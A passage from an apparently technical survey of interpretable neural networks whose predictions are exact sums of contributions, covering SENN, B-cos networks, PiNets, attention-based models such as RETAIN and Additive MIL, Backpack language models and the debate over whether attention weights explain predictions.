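Increasing stability generally reduced accuracy somewhat, although a mild penalty on instability often improved accuracy, probably by reducing overfitting. SENN was also substantially more stable than the post-hoc methods, including LIME and SHAP, which fit a simple model around each prediction. The test was, if anything, harder for SENN, because the search for the worst nearby input could follow gradients against SENN but was limited to 40 attempts against LIME and 200 against the other methods.

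When the concepts are learned, however, unstable concepts can make SENN look more stable, because the stability measure divides the change in the coefficients by the change in the concepts. If the coefficients change by 1, the score is 1 when the concepts also change by 1, but 0.1 when they change by 10.

### Attacks on the concepts

In *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*, Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019) trained a SENN with 12 concepts on MNIST and attacked the concepts directly. They searched for changes of at most 0.3 per pixel that would give an image the concept values of a different digit without changing the predicted class.

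After one such attack, an image of a 9 had concept values close to those of a 2, but the network still classified it as a 9. The coefficients hardly changed, so a test of their stability would not have revealed the problem. Across the test set, the distance in concept values between an attacked image and an image of another digit was typically smaller than the distance between an ordinary image and its nearest neighbour of the same digit.

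The sum remained exact, because the network computed its score for 9 from those concept values. But anyone who interpreted the concepts through their example images would have concluded that the 9 had the features of a 2. These were deliberate attacks, so they don't show how often such mismatches happen by accident. Zheng and colleagues suggest training on attacked images or requiring the concepts themselves to be stable.

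Even without an attack, it is hard to be sure what a learned concept means. In one MNIST model, the examples for one concept were mostly 7s, apparently because of their diagonal strokes, and those for another were mostly stylised 2s. But 7s share more than diagonal strokes, and the highest-scoring images don't show what a medium value means. *Aligned explanations in neural networks* (Lobet and Chiaromonte, 2026) calls the labelling of concepts subjective and inconsistent, and argues that a model with unambiguous concepts wouldn't need varying coefficients. That seems too strong, because concepts can interact, and a sum with constant coefficients can't express this.

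Some models keep the coefficients constant and put all the complexity in the concepts. PrototypeDL, another model that Zheng and colleagues attacked, computes the distances between an input and 15 learned prototypes and passes them to a linear classifier. After the attack, the prototype nearest to a 2 was a 0, but the model still predicted 2. Concept bottleneck models predict human-named concepts, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and use only these for the final prediction. According to *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), this can reduce accuracy because the named concepts may not cover everything relevant, so some designs add a side channel for other information. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a language model whose internal state is a sum of known concepts, unknown concepts and a remainder. Each term's contribution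 to a prediction can be calculated exactly, but an unknown concept's contribution is of little use to a reader.

### B-cos networks

An ordinary network whose only nonlinear step is a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, already has input-dependent coefficients. For any given input, some units output zero and the others form a linear model, so the network's output is exactly $W(x)\,x + b(x)$, where $W(x)$ holds the coefficients and $b(x)$ is the offset for that input.

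This formula has two drawbacks as an explanation. The term $b(x)$ collects the effects of the constants in all the layers and doesn't belong to any feature. The coefficients $W(x)$ tend to look like noise. Removing the constants solves only the first problem. The coefficients of a network without constants equal its slopes, so SENN's penalty would be zero, but the coefficients can look as noisy as before.

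Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, remove the constants and also replace the linear units with units that compute

$$\text{B-cos}(x; w) = |\cos(x, w)|^{B-1}\;\hat{w}^\top x$$

Here $\hat{w}$ is the weight vector scaled to length 1, and $\cos(x, w)$ is the cosine of the angle between the input and the weights. The designer chooses the exponent $B$. With $B=1$, the unit is linear. Larger values of $B$ weaken the response to inputs that point in a different direction from the weights.

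For example, the input $(3,4)$ points in the same direction as the weights $\hat{w} = (0.6, 0.8)$, so the output is 5 for every $B$. The input $(5,0)$ has the same length, but its cosine with $\hat{w}$ is 0.6, so the output is 3 for $B=1$ and $0.6 \cdot 3 = 1.8$ for $B=2$.

For a given input, the cosine factor is just a number, and we can multiply the weights by it. Each layer $j$ then multiplies its input $a_j$ by a matrix $\widetilde{W}_j(a_j)$, and multiplying these matrices turns the whole network of $L$ layers into a single linear map:

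$$f(x) = \widetilde{W}_L(a_L) \cdots \widetilde{W}_2(a_2)\,\widetilde{W}_1(x)\,x = W_{1\to L}(x)\,x$$

Each class has one row in $W_{1\to L}(x)$. Multiplying each entry of that row by the corresponding pixel value gives contributions that add up exactly to the network's output for that class. The same method can explain any unit inside the network. Böhle and colleagues found units that responded to wheels or faces, and several that responded to watermarks. Watermarks can help a classifier if they are more common in some classes than in others.

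### Why the coefficients come to resemble the input

The output of a B-cos unit can't exceed the length of its input, and it reaches this maximum only if the weights and the input point in the same direction. Training rewards a high score for the correct class and low scores for the others. To produce a high score, the units have to align their weights with patterns typical of the class, and a larger $B$ makes this alignment more important.

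This reduces a problem with linear weights, which is that they depend on what the model has to cancel as well as on the signal. Böhle and colleagues compared two tasks with the same positive examples but different negative ones. The best linear weights differed considerably between the tasks, but with a large $B$, the weights pointed towards the positive examples in both.

The benefit comes with a drawback, as the brain recording with the heartbeat disturbance shows. The weights 1 and −1 recover the signal perfectly, but they are almost at right angles to a typical input such as $(6,5)$. A unit with these weights and $B=2$ would output only 0.06 out of a possible 7.8, so the design discourages the subtraction that a linear model would use.

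Coefficients that resemble the input aren't proof of a good explanation either. The trivial coefficients $f(x)\,x/\|x\|^2$ are perfectly aligned with the input for every function $f$. The coefficients of a B-cos unit mean more because its weights are fixed after training, so a strong response requires the input to match a learned pattern. How closely it must match depends on $B$. *Interpretable Diffusion Models with B-cos Networks* (2025) states the alignment property for $B$ much larger than 1, but with the common choice $B=2$, a unit still reaches half its maximum when the input is at 45 degrees to the weights.

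B-cos contributions also depend on interactions between inputs. In the unit with weights $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $B=2$, the input $(3,4)$ gives contributions of 1.8 and 3.2. If $x_2$ drops to zero, the cosine falls from 1 to 0.6 and the contribution of $x_1$ falls to 1.08.

### What B-cos costs on ImageNet

To test the explanations, Böhle and colleagues arranged nine images of different classes in a grid and measured how much of the positive contribution to each class fell on the correct image. The B-cos explanations scored nearly perfectly and beat all the post-hoc methods in the comparison. However, these grids are easier than normal photographs because each object occupies its own cell and the test used only images that the network had classified confidently and correctly.

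The loss in accuracy was small. Top-1 accuracy, the share of images whose highest-scoring class is correct, fell from 77.3% to 75.4% for InceptionNet and from 73.3% to 71.7% for ResNet-34, but rose from 69.0% to 69.6% for VGG-11. DenseNet-121 fell from 74.4% to 73.3%, and longer training recovered the difference. B-cos networks also took up to 60% longer to train and to make predictions.

On CIFAR-10, accuracy peaked at 93.8% with $B=1.25$ and fell to 92.4% with $B=2.5$, while the grid scores improved considerably. The designer must therefore choose between slightly better predictions and more readable coefficients.

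### Converting existing networks

Training a large network from scratch takes a lot of compute, so Arya, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *B-cosification*, convert existing trained networks into B-cos networks. An ordinary network is equivalent to a B-cos network with $B=1$, unscaled weights and added constants. They delete the constants, set $B$ to 2 and continue training.

Arya and colleagues also have to change the image format. B-cos networks use six colour channels: red, green, blue and their complements $1-r$, $1-g$ and $1-b$. With only the usual three channels, a black pixel is all zeros and could never contribute to the output. To keep the network's function the same, they halve each weight in the first layer and give the complementary channel the negative of the halved weight.

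The table shows some of their top-1 accuracies on ImageNet. ViT-Ti is a very small vision transformer and ViT-L is a large one. Transformers combine parts of an image through attention, which also computes its coefficients from the input and so can be part of the linear map.

| Network | Ordinary | B-cos from scratch | Converted to B-cos |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.8% | 68.7% | 71.5% |
| ResNet-50, original training | 76.1% | 75.9% | 76.5% |
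| ResNet-50, improved training | 80.9% | 75.9% | 77.3% |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.4% | 73.6% | 76.3% |
| ViT-Ti | 70.3% | 60.0% | 69.3% |
| ViT-L | 75.8% | 75.1% | 75.5% |

Converted networks beat the ordinary ones in five of the twelve comparisons, but they also received extra training, which could account for some of the gains. Converting the ResNet-50 with improved training, a more demanding baseline, lowered accuracy by 3.6 points. On average, converted networks were 2.5 points more accurate than B-cos networks trained from scratch, and they reached the same accuracy as those networks in about a fifth of the training time.

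Deleting the constants was essential for the explanations. When Arya and colleagues left them in a ResNet-18, only 47% of the positive contributions in the grid test fell on the correct image. Deleting them raised the share to 88% and left accuracy almost unchanged.

They also converted CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a text. The converted model can show which pixels match "a photo of a cow". It was somewhat less accurate than the original on new classification tasks.

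### B-cos language models

In *B-cos LM*, Wang, Rao and colleagues (2025) converted BERT, an older language model, and two related models into text classifiers. Each model represents a token (a word or part of a word) as a list of numbers called an embedding. The token's contribution is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by its matching coefficient.

BERT's accuracy fell by at most about one percentage point on news topic and hate speech classification. On film reviews it fell from 94.1% to 89.9%, so errors rose by about 70%. Additional pretraining after the conversion raised accuracy on the reviews to 91.8%.

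In a deletion test that masked tokens, the B-cos explanations led to larger drops in the predicted probability than any post-hoc method. The average advantage over the best methods on ordinary BERT was almost 15 percentage points, but that comparison involves two different models, and the B-cos model may simply react more strongly to masking. On the same B-cos model, the advantage over the best post-hoc method was 6 points for news, 5 for film reviews and 15 for hate speech.

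They also joined texts from different classes and measured how much of the positive contribution to each class fell on the matching text. This test requires no masking. B-cos scored highest on news and hate speech. On film reviews, it scored 70.3%, slightly below the 71.3% of a method that estimates Shapley values on ordinary BERT.

A larger $B$ makes the explanation look tidier by concentrating it on fewer tokens, but it can also make the model worse. In the hate-speech data, 49% of the test examples with the word "black" had the positive label. Ordinary BERT assigned this label to 53% of them, and B-cos models assigned it to 57% with $B=1.5$ and 74% with $B=2.5$. The explanations can help people find such a bias, but here raising $B$ to make them sparser also made the bias stronger. Wang and colleagues used $B=1.5$ in their main experiments, below the 2 that is usual for images, and they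 warn against excessively large values.

Researchers have since extended the approach to other kinds of networks. *B-cos GNNs* (2026) applies it to graphs, which consist of nodes and the links between them. *FaCT* (2025) combines B-cos layers with sparse autoencoders, networks that express another network's internal values as combinations of a few learned concepts. It can then measure the contributions of concepts as well as pixels, though the concepts still need a reliable interpretation, as in SENN.

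### Pointwise-interpretable Networks

Lobet and Chiaromonte call an explanation aligned if the model first computes the coefficients and then combines them with unambiguous features in one simple final step. B-cos networks don't meet this definition, because their linear form appears only after all the layers are multiplied together. It isn't obvious why the distinction should matter to a reader, since the contributions are exact either way.

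Their own design, the Pointwise-interpretable Network (PiNet), has an encoder that processes the input $x$ and a decoder that produces one coefficient $\pi_d(x)$ for each feature $z_d$:

$$y = a + \sum_d \pi_d(x)\,z_d$$

The features $z$ can be the original pixels or anything else the designer finds meaningful. For example, a network could process raw audio but explain its prediction through a spectrogram, which shows the strength of each frequency over time. PiNets use neither learned concepts nor SENN's penalty. Since any function fits this formula, they need another restriction, which comes mainly from the decoder's structure.

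Lobet and Chiaromonte demonstrate this with artificial images of circles, squares and triangles, where the network has to detect whether an image contains a triangle. PiNets with an unsuitable decoder predicted accurately, but their coefficients looked random, because the encoder had already computed the answer and the decoder only converted it into a form that summed to the right score. When the decoder mirrored the encoder's convolutional layers, the coefficients highlighted the triangles, even though training used only one label per image.

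These maps were not clearly better than Grad-CAM's. Lobet and Chiaromonte scored each map by how well it covered the triangles and left out everything else. When they used the true outlines to choose the best cut-off for each method, standard PiNets did worse than Grad-CAM. Averaging ten PiNets, which preserves the linear form, closed the gap. Including 25 true outlines in the training data made the maps almost perfect. Without any cut-off, all the PiNets with a suitable decoder tended to beat Grad-CAM.

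An aligned explanation may not show what the coefficients depend on. Lobet and Chiaromonte give the example of a network that highlights a cat because it has detected the litter box next to it. The contributions all fall on the cat, but they might disappear without the box. To check for this, they multiplied each image by its coefficients and fed the result back into the network. Accuracy often fell, by very different amounts even among networks with the same design, and fell least for the averaged PiNets. They regard this test as only preliminary.

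They also applied a PiNet to satellite images of floods. This version adds up the coefficients without multiplying them by pixel values, so it is a sum-pooling network with one evidence map per class. It was trained only on each image's total flooded and dry areas. For water, its maps' overlap with hand-drawn ones (shared area divided by combined area) was 0.26, compared with 0.33 for a network trained on the hand-drawn maps. For dry land, both scored about 0.82. Lobet and Chiaromonte attribute the sharper maps to the more informative training target. But a map that gave every pixel the same probability of being flooded could also produce the correct total, so much of the sharpness probably comes from the decoder and the pretrained encoder.

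## Attention weights as the weights of a sum

Attention is the best-known way of computing coefficients from the input. Its coefficients, called attention weights, are non-negative and sum to one. Ji and colleagues list this constraint, along with SENN's penalty and the B-cos architecture, as a way of making coefficients meaningful. The constraint is weak because it limits how large a weight can be but still lets it depend on any part of the input.

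### From scores to a weighted sum

An attention layer receives a list of items, such as the words of a sentence or the patches of an image, each in the form of a vector $h_i$. A small network computes a score $s_i$ for every item. The softmax turns the scores into weights, and the layer outputs the weighted sum of the vectors:

$$a_i = \frac{\exp(s_i)}{\sum_j \exp(s_j)}, \qquad z = \sum_i a_i h_i$$

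Scores of 2.2 and 0, for example, give weights of 0.9 and 0.1. If a third item with a score of 2.2 joins the list, the first weight drops to 0.47, although the first item has not changed. If all the scores are equal, the layer computes a plain average, as in global average pooling. The softmax never produces a weight of exactly zero, unlike variants that select only some of the inputs.

The idea is older than this formula. Larochelle and Hinton (2010), in *Learning to Combine Foveal Glimpses with a Third-Order Boltzmann Machine*, trained a model to classify images from a few glimpses and to choose where to take them.

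The weighted sum became popular through machine translation. Earlier translation networks compressed the source sentence into a single vector, which worked poorly for long sentences. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) kept one vector per source word and computed a new weighted sum of these vectors for each word of the translation. On English-to-French translation, this raised the BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, from 17.8 to 26.8.

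They also plotted the weights as a grid of English against French words. For "European Economic Area", the bright cells run backwards because French reverses the word order. For the article in "l'homme", the network put weight on both "the" and "man", which makes sense because the form of the article depends on the noun. *Show, Attend and Tell* (Xu, Ba and colleagues, 2015) applied attention to image captioning and displayed the weights for each word as a bright area on the photograph.

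Such pictures don't show exactly how much each English word contributes to the translation. In the translation network, each English word's vector comes from recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time and carry information from each step to the next. The vector for "Area" therefore contains information about the whole sentence, though mostly about nearby words. Nonlinear layers also follow the sum, so the weights don't divide the output into one term per word.

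### Weight and contribution

The division is exact if only a linear classifier, with weights $w$ and constant $b$, follows the attention layer:

$$w^\top z + b = b + \sum_i a_i\,(w^\top h_i)$$

The exchange argument for class activation maps also applies here, but with unequal weights. The class score $w^\top h_i$ measures how strongly item $i$ supports the class, and the item contributes $a_i$ times that score to the sum.

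Suppose the items with weights 0.9 and 0.1 have class scores of 0.1 and −5, and $b$ is zero:

| Item | Attention weight | Class score | Contribution | Logit if the item is removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | 0.1 | +0.09 | −5 |
| Second | 0.1 | −5 | −0.5 | +0.1 |

The logit is −0.41, so the item with a tenth of the weight determines the prediction. A heat map of the weights would highlight the other item, and it couldn't show that the decisive item counts against the class, because attention weights are never negative. Researchers have studied how often this happens in trained networks by altering or replacing the weights.

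The last column shows that contributions have limits too. Without the first item, the softmax gives the second a weight of 1, and the logit falls to −5. The first item contributes only 0.09, but including it raises the logit by 4.59, mainly by reducing the second item's weight. This interaction is hidden in the coefficients, like the one in $(x_1+x_2)^2$.

The split also depends on where the constant goes, as in any sum. With $b = 2$, the logit is 1.59. Because the weights sum to one, adding 2 to both class scores instead of to the sum gives the same logit, but the contributions become 1.89 and −0.3, and the first item dominates.

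### Hospital visits and medical codes

For the sum to be readable, each item's vector should depend only on that item, and only linear steps should follow the sum. *RETAIN* (Choi, Bahadori and colleagues, 2016) presents a model of medical records that meets both conditions.

A patient's record is a sequence of visits, each with codes for diagnoses, drugs and procedures. RETAIN has a fixed vector for every code and adds up the vectors of the codes from one visit, so a visit's vector contains nothing from other visits. Two recurrent networks then process the record from the latest visit to the earliest. One computes an attention weight $\alpha_j$ for each visit. The other computes a vector $\beta_j$ of numbers between −1 and 1, which rescales the entries of the visit's vector. Code $k$ at visit $j$ contributes

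$$\alpha_j\; w^\top(\beta_j \odot u_k)\; x_{jk}$$

to the logit, where $u_k$ is the code's vector, $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and $x_{jk}$ is 1 if the code is present and 0 otherwise. A code can count against the diagnosis even though the attention weights are all positive.

Choi and colleagues used RETAIN to predict heart failure from the preceding 18 months of records, with 3,884 patients who developed it and 28,903 who did not. Its AUC was 0.871, the same as that of an ordinary recurrent network. A small dense network reached 0.826 and logistic regression 0.790, but the inputs to both were only counts of each code, without the order of events. RETAIN's main drawback was slower training. It needed about 30 passes through the data, while the recurrent network needed about 10, at nearly the same time per pass.

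For one patient, recent heart conditions contributed a lot to the predicted risk and old skin problems almost nothing. When Choi and colleagues reversed the order of the visits, the predicted risk fell from 24.7% to 9.0%.

They also added two heart drugs to the record, and the predicted risk fell to 21.7%. The drugs contributed negatively, and the contributions of valve disease and irregular heartbeat also shrank, even though those codes hadn't changed. Choi and colleagues compute contributions with the attention weights held fixed, so a code's influence on the weights doesn't appear in its own contribution. They suggest that the lower prediction shows the benefit of proper medication, but as with the asthma curve, the model alone can't support that conclusion.

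Some information can affect the prediction without appearing in the explanation. In another version of RETAIN, the networks that compute the weights also receive the time of each visit, which raised the AUC by 0.003. Time has no term of its own in the sum, so no contribution can show its effect.

### Tissue images as bags of patches

Multiple instance learning (MIL) deals with data in which only collections of items, called bags, have labels. In a typical case, a pathologist records that a tissue image contains cancer without marking where, and the network must classify the image from hundreds of unlabelled patches.

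One approach scores every patch separately and combines the scores, for instance by taking the maximum. This is easy to interpret but often less accurate. Another approach averages the patches' vectors before classifying them. Ilse, Tomczak and Welling (2018), in *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning*, replaced the plain average with attention, using the score

$$s_k = w_a^\top \tanh(V h_k)$$

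where the matrix $V$ and the vector $w_a$ are learned. Each vector $h_k$ depends only on its own patch. The softmax supplies the only connection between patches before the classifier.

On 100 images of colon tissue, attention reached an AUC of 0.968, compared with 0.940 for averaging the vectors and 0.914 for taking the maximum patch score. On 58 breast cancer images, a version of attention with an extra gate reached 0.799, practically the same as the 0.796 for averaging. Attention therefore didn't reduce accuracy on either data set, though both are very small and their images are much smaller than whole slides.

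Ilse and colleagues call the weights a proxy for patch scores. In their experiments, the pooling comes just before the network's last layer, so they could have multiplied each patch's weight by its class score to get its contribution, but they displayed the weights instead. On colon tissue, the bright patches largely matched the cells whose type defined the label.

Their heat maps also rescale the weights so that the smallest becomes 0 and the largest 1. With 672 patches, an even distribution gives each patch about 0.0015. If the weights ranged only from 0.0014 to 0.0016, the map would still run from black to white. An image without cancer also gets a brightest patch, because its weights must still sum to one.

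### Scoring each patch before the sum

Pathology models often have several nonlinear layers after the attention layer. Javed, Juyal and colleagues argue in *Additive MIL* (2022) that attention maps are then a poor guide to the prediction. Benign tissue that resembles cancer may get a high weight because it is evidence against cancer. With three classes, the weight doesn't show which class a patch supports. Two patches with moderate weights may also provide strong evidence only in combination, and the classifier combines them after the weights have been computed.

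Their remedy is to change the order of two operations. If $g$ is the classifier, they replace

$$g\Big(\sum_i a_i h_i\Big) \qquad\text{with}\qquad \sum_i g(a_i h_i)$$

Each patch now makes a positive or negative contribution to every class, and these contributions add up to the logits. If $g$ is linear without a constant, the two formulas are identical. Otherwise the additive version is more restricted. For example, let each $a_i h_i$ be a single number and let $g(t) = \max(0, t-1)$. Two patches with values of 0.8 each give 0.6 in the original version, because their sum exceeds 1, but 0 in the additive version, because neither value does so alone.

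Javed and colleagues tested the change on three whole-slide tasks: detecting breast cancer metastases (Camelyon16), subtyping lung cancer, and subtyping kidney cancer. TransMIL is a transformer that exchanges information between patches before classifying the slide.

| Model (AUC) | Metastases | Lung subtypes | Kidney subtypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 0.707 | 0.925 | 0.980 |
| Averaging, additive | 0.687 | 0.924 | 0.974 |
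| Attention | 0.750 | 0.946 | 0.978 |
| Attention, additive | 0.846 | 0.941 | 0.983 |
| TransMIL | 0.775 | 0.932 | 0.983 |
| TransMIL, additive | 0.844 | 0.934 | 0.986 |

The additive constraint hardly changed the results for lung and kidney cancer. On the metastasis data, it raised the AUC of the attention model by almost 0.1. Javed and colleagues suspect that the constraint reduces overfitting, which is plausible with so few slides. But the test set had only 129 slides and they report no error bars, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

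A pathologist outlined the cancer on the metastasis test slides so that the two maps could be compared. Both maps came from the same additive model, so model accuracy could not explain the difference between them. The area under the precision–recall curve was 0.42 for the contributions and 0.36 for the attention weights. Neither is high, but the cancer often covers less than 1% of a slide.

The contributions also helped find the causes of errors. In one case, the model had mistaken one subtype of kidney cancer for another. Both maps highlighted the adjacent adrenal gland, but only the additive map showed that this tissue was the model's evidence for the wrong subtype. In a healthy slide the model had labelled malignant, the additive map highlighted germinal centres, which are normal structures in lymph nodes. Javed and colleagues then found the same mistake in other slides.

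They also prove that each patch's contribution is proportional to its Shapley value, the average effect of adding it to other patches. This holds in general only if the attention weights stay fixed when patches are removed. If the weights are recomputed after each removal and an empty list is scored as zero, the Shapley values in the two-item example are about 2.3 and −2.8, which are not proportional to the contributions of 0.09 and −0.5.

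A further problem with the additive version of TransMIL is that its transformer mixes information between patches before the sum. A term assigned to one patch can therefore depend on the others, much as a grid location in ResNet-50 can depend on the whole photograph.

Post-hoc methods remain competitive in multiple instance learning (MIL). *Model Agnostic Interpretability for Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, 2022) reports that these methods identified the relevant items up to 30% more accurately than existing interpretable MIL models, though that comparison predates Additive MIL.

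Later work has mostly tried to show what the evidence is as well as where it is. *SI-MIL* (2023) trains an attention model together with a linear model of hand-crafted tissue measurements, so each term in the linear model refers to a known property of the tissue. *Label-free Concept Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Histopathology* (2025) argues that this approach inherits errors from the network that detects cell nuclei, and that Additive MIL's heat maps give users limited insight. It also attributes the large contributions of some low-attention patches to nonlinear layers. The two-item example has the same problem without such layers, so removing them would not solve it.

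In *Prototype-Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Whole Slide Image Classification*, Sun, van Midden and colleagues (2025) base predictions on concepts learned by a sparse autoencoder and let users intervene. They report accuracy comparable to that of leading MIL models on two data sets. *CAR-MIL* (2026) instead keeps attention and regularises it with counterfactuals.

### Language models with fixed word senses

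A language model predicts the next token of a text, and the meaning of a word depends heavily on its context. Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues (2023), in *Backpack Language Models*, put this dependence entirely into the weights. Every token in the vocabulary has 16 sense vectors, which are the same in every text. A transformer computes how much weight each of them gets in the current context. The logit of a candidate $v$ for the next token is

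$$\sum_{j}\sum_{\ell=1}^{16} \alpha_{j\ell}\;\, E_v^\top C(x_j)_\ell$$

where $C(x_j)_\ell$ is sense $\ell$ of the $j$-th token so far and $E_v$ is the output vector of the candidate. For each sense number $\ell$, the weights $\alpha_{j\ell}$ over the tokens sum to one.

The product $E_v^\top C(x_j)_\ell$ doesn't depend on the context, so anyone can list in advance which tokens a sense favours. For "science", sense 3 favours "fiction" and sense 10 favours "settled". These senses don't correspond to dictionary senses, and many are harder to name.

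Fixed senses make it possible to edit the model. In many profession names, such as "nurse" and "CEO", sense 10 carries a gender stereotype. Hewitt and colleagues measured bias by dividing the probability of the more likely pronoun, "he" or "she", by the probability of the other, so a ratio of 1 means no bias. Deleting sense 10 from these words lowered the average ratio from 4.34 to 2.88, and choosing the amount to remove for each profession lowered it to 2.16. A similar edit to an ordinary transformer's word vectors lowered its ratio only from 7.02 to 6.72.

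The transformer that computes the weights doesn't use the sense vectors, so deleting a sense removes exactly its own term from the logits. But deleting a whole word from the text can change all the weights.

The largest Backpack had 170 million parameters, 124 million of them in the transformer. It matched a separate transformer with 124 million parameters on held-out web text, with a perplexity of 20.1 against 20.2 (lower is better). It was better at predicting the last word of long passages (37.5% accuracy against 34.9%) but worse on a test of English grammar (76.3% against 81.9%), and it took longer to converge in training. In shorter training runs with a smaller model, reducing the number of senses from 16 to one raised the perplexity from 26.0 to 38.6.

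Skianis, Meladianos and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Backpack Language Models*, compared models of equal size, which makes the cost clearer. At about 70 million parameters, the perplexity was 21.09 for a transformer and 24.60 for a Backpack. They attribute part of the gap to the non-negative weights, which can ignore an unsuitable sense but can't subtract it. Their own model uses the difference between two sets of attention weights:

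$$\alpha_{j\ell} = a_{j\ell} - \lambda_\ell\, a'_{j\ell}$$

Both $a$ and $a'$ come from a softmax, and the model learns the factor $\lambda_\ell$ for each sense. In a financial text, for example, the river sense of "bank" can get a weight of −0.50. This design lowered the perplexity to 23.52 while keeping the sum exact. With 350 million parameters, the perplexity fell less, from 20.48 to 19.96, compared with 18.02 for a transformer.

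Skianis and colleagues also measured how much of the remaining perplexity gap to the transformer comes from the linear last step. Adding a small nonlinear network after the sum lowered the perplexity only from 23.52 to 23.09, closing 18% of the gap, but the terms no longer added up to the logits, with a relative error of 66%. Most of the gap seems to come from depth. The sense vectors use up parameters, which left room for only eight transformer layers instead of 14, and an ordinary transformer with eight layers had a perplexity of 23.38.

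All these models are tiny by current standards, and Hewitt and colleagues left open whether Backpacks would remain competitive at larger sizes. *Character-level Chinese Backpack Language Models* (2023) extends the design to Chinese characters. Skianis and colleagues list follow-ups from 2026, including work on transferring senses between languages and on adding them to already trained transformers.

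Hewitt and colleagues don't claim that Backpacks are inherently interpretable, and they doubt that any architecture is. A reader can see that a sense of "bank" added 2 points to the logit of "loan", but not why that sense got its weight, because a transformer computes the weights.

### Why an ordinary transformer does not qualify

Hewitt and colleagues show that a single attention layer applied directly to word vectors is a Backpack. Such a layer usually runs several attention computations, called heads, in parallel, and each head supplies one sense vector per word. A transformer stacks many of these layers, with nonlinear feed-forward layers in between.

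A transformer's logits are also a sum. Every layer adds its output to a running vector at each position, and a linear map turns the final vector into logits. Apart from a rescaling step before this map, the logits therefore consist of one term for each head and each feed-forward layer, plus one for the original word vector. Most of these terms measure what a part of the network contributed, but a reader usually wants to know how much each part of the text contributed.

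Dividing a head's term among the positions doesn't solve this, because after the first layer the vector at each position mixes several tokens. Suppose the first layer makes the vector at position 2 from 70% of token 1 and 30% of token 2, and the second layer gives position 2 a weight of 0.9. Even without any nonlinear steps, token 1 then has a share of 0.63 in the result and token 2 has 0.27, but a heat map of the second layer would still highlight token 2.

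In a real transformer, the feed-forward layers make even this multiplication inexact. B-cos language models avoid this inexactness because each layer is a linear map for the given input. In the general form, a late term's feature group is all the preceding text. A Backpack uses the mixed vectors only to compute the weights, not as terms in the sum.

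## The evidence on whether attention weights explain predictions

A heat map of attention weights is easy to produce and read, and it suggests that the model based its prediction on the highlighted words. In 2019, several groups tested whether this was true, mostly on text classifiers with a single attention layer on top of a recurrent network. They disagreed much more about what their results meant than about the results themselves.

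### Agreement with other measures of importance

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, trained models on seven text classification tasks, on question answering, and on deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Their main encoder, which turns words into vectors before the attention layer, was a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads the text in both directions. For each text, they compared the attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance: the gradient, which measures how sensitive the prediction is to the word, and the change in the prediction when they left the word out.

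They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. On film reviews, τ between weights and gradients averaged 0.37, so the two rankings agreed on the order of just over two thirds of all word pairs, compared with half by chance. Across all tasks, the averages ranged from 0.08 to 0.47.

With a simpler encoder that processes each word separately, the averages rose to between 0.48 and 0.84. Part of this increase comes from how Jain and Wallace computed the gradients. They held the attention weights fixed, and in the simple model this makes each gradient equal to the weight times a factor that depends only on the word. The leave-one-out measure doesn't have this problem, and its agreement with the attention weights also rose, by almost 0.4 on average.

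Long texts contain many irrelevant words, whose more or less random ranking lowers τ. Jain and Wallace acknowledge this but point out that it should also lower the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out scores, which was considerably higher. They don't claim that either measure is the correct one.

### Different weights with the same prediction

Jain and Wallace also changed the attention weights of trained models while keeping everything else fixed. In one negative film review, the word "waste" had a high weight. Shuffling the weights at random typically changed the predicted probability by only 0.006. They then searched for weights that were as different as possible from the original ones but changed the prediction by at most 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). In the same review, they could move the emphasis from "waste" to "was" with practically no effect. They found such alternatives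 for many texts in every data set. The main exception was the hospital records of patients whom a model had identified as diabetic. A few words in these records are decisive, and moving the weights away from them did change the prediction.

Different attention weights can give nearly the same prediction when the vectors being averaged have similar class scores. For example, if the vectors at three positions have scores of −5, −4.8 and −5.1, their weighted average lies between −5.1 and −4.8 for any non-negative weights that sum to one. A recurrent encoder can produce such similar scores by carrying the evidence for a class to many positions.

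Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, object that no model produced the alternative weights. A trained model computes the weights for every text with the same parameters, whereas Jain and Wallace adjusted them separately for each text. An average film review in their data has 179 tokens, and a binary classifier reduces these to one number, so unsurprisingly, many sets of weights give the same result. Wiegreffe and Pinter also reject the assumption that a prediction can have only one explanation. An example reproduced in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) supports them. In it, John and Sandra both travel to the garden, and the original weights focus on "garden" in the sentence about Sandra. Putting the weight on the other "garden" would lead to the same answer. Wiegreffe and Pinter say that the alternative weights for question answering did pick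 another occurrence of the correct word.

"Attention is not not Explanation" first tested whether the models needed attention at all, by forcing all the weights to be equal. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes data set but only from 0.964 to 0.960 on one of two news data sets. The paper excluded both news data sets because weights a model barely needs can't explain much about its predictions.

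On the remaining four data sets, they trained complete models to imitate the original predictions with attention weights as different as possible. The F1 scores stayed at the original level, although the weights differed by at least 0.4 on a scale with a maximum of 0.69. The alternatives were usually less extreme than those of Jain and Wallace, but on single sentences from film reviews the weights could change almost without limit. In *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022), this method produced alternative weights for classification but not for question answering or sentence inference.

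A second model with the same predictions may have reached them in another way, so it doesn't prove the first model's attention weights wrong. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore tested whether the weights were useful in another model. They trained a simple network that processes each word separately and gave it fixed attention weights from different sources.

| Source of the weights (F1 score) | Diabetes | Anaemia | Review sentences | Film reviews |
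|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
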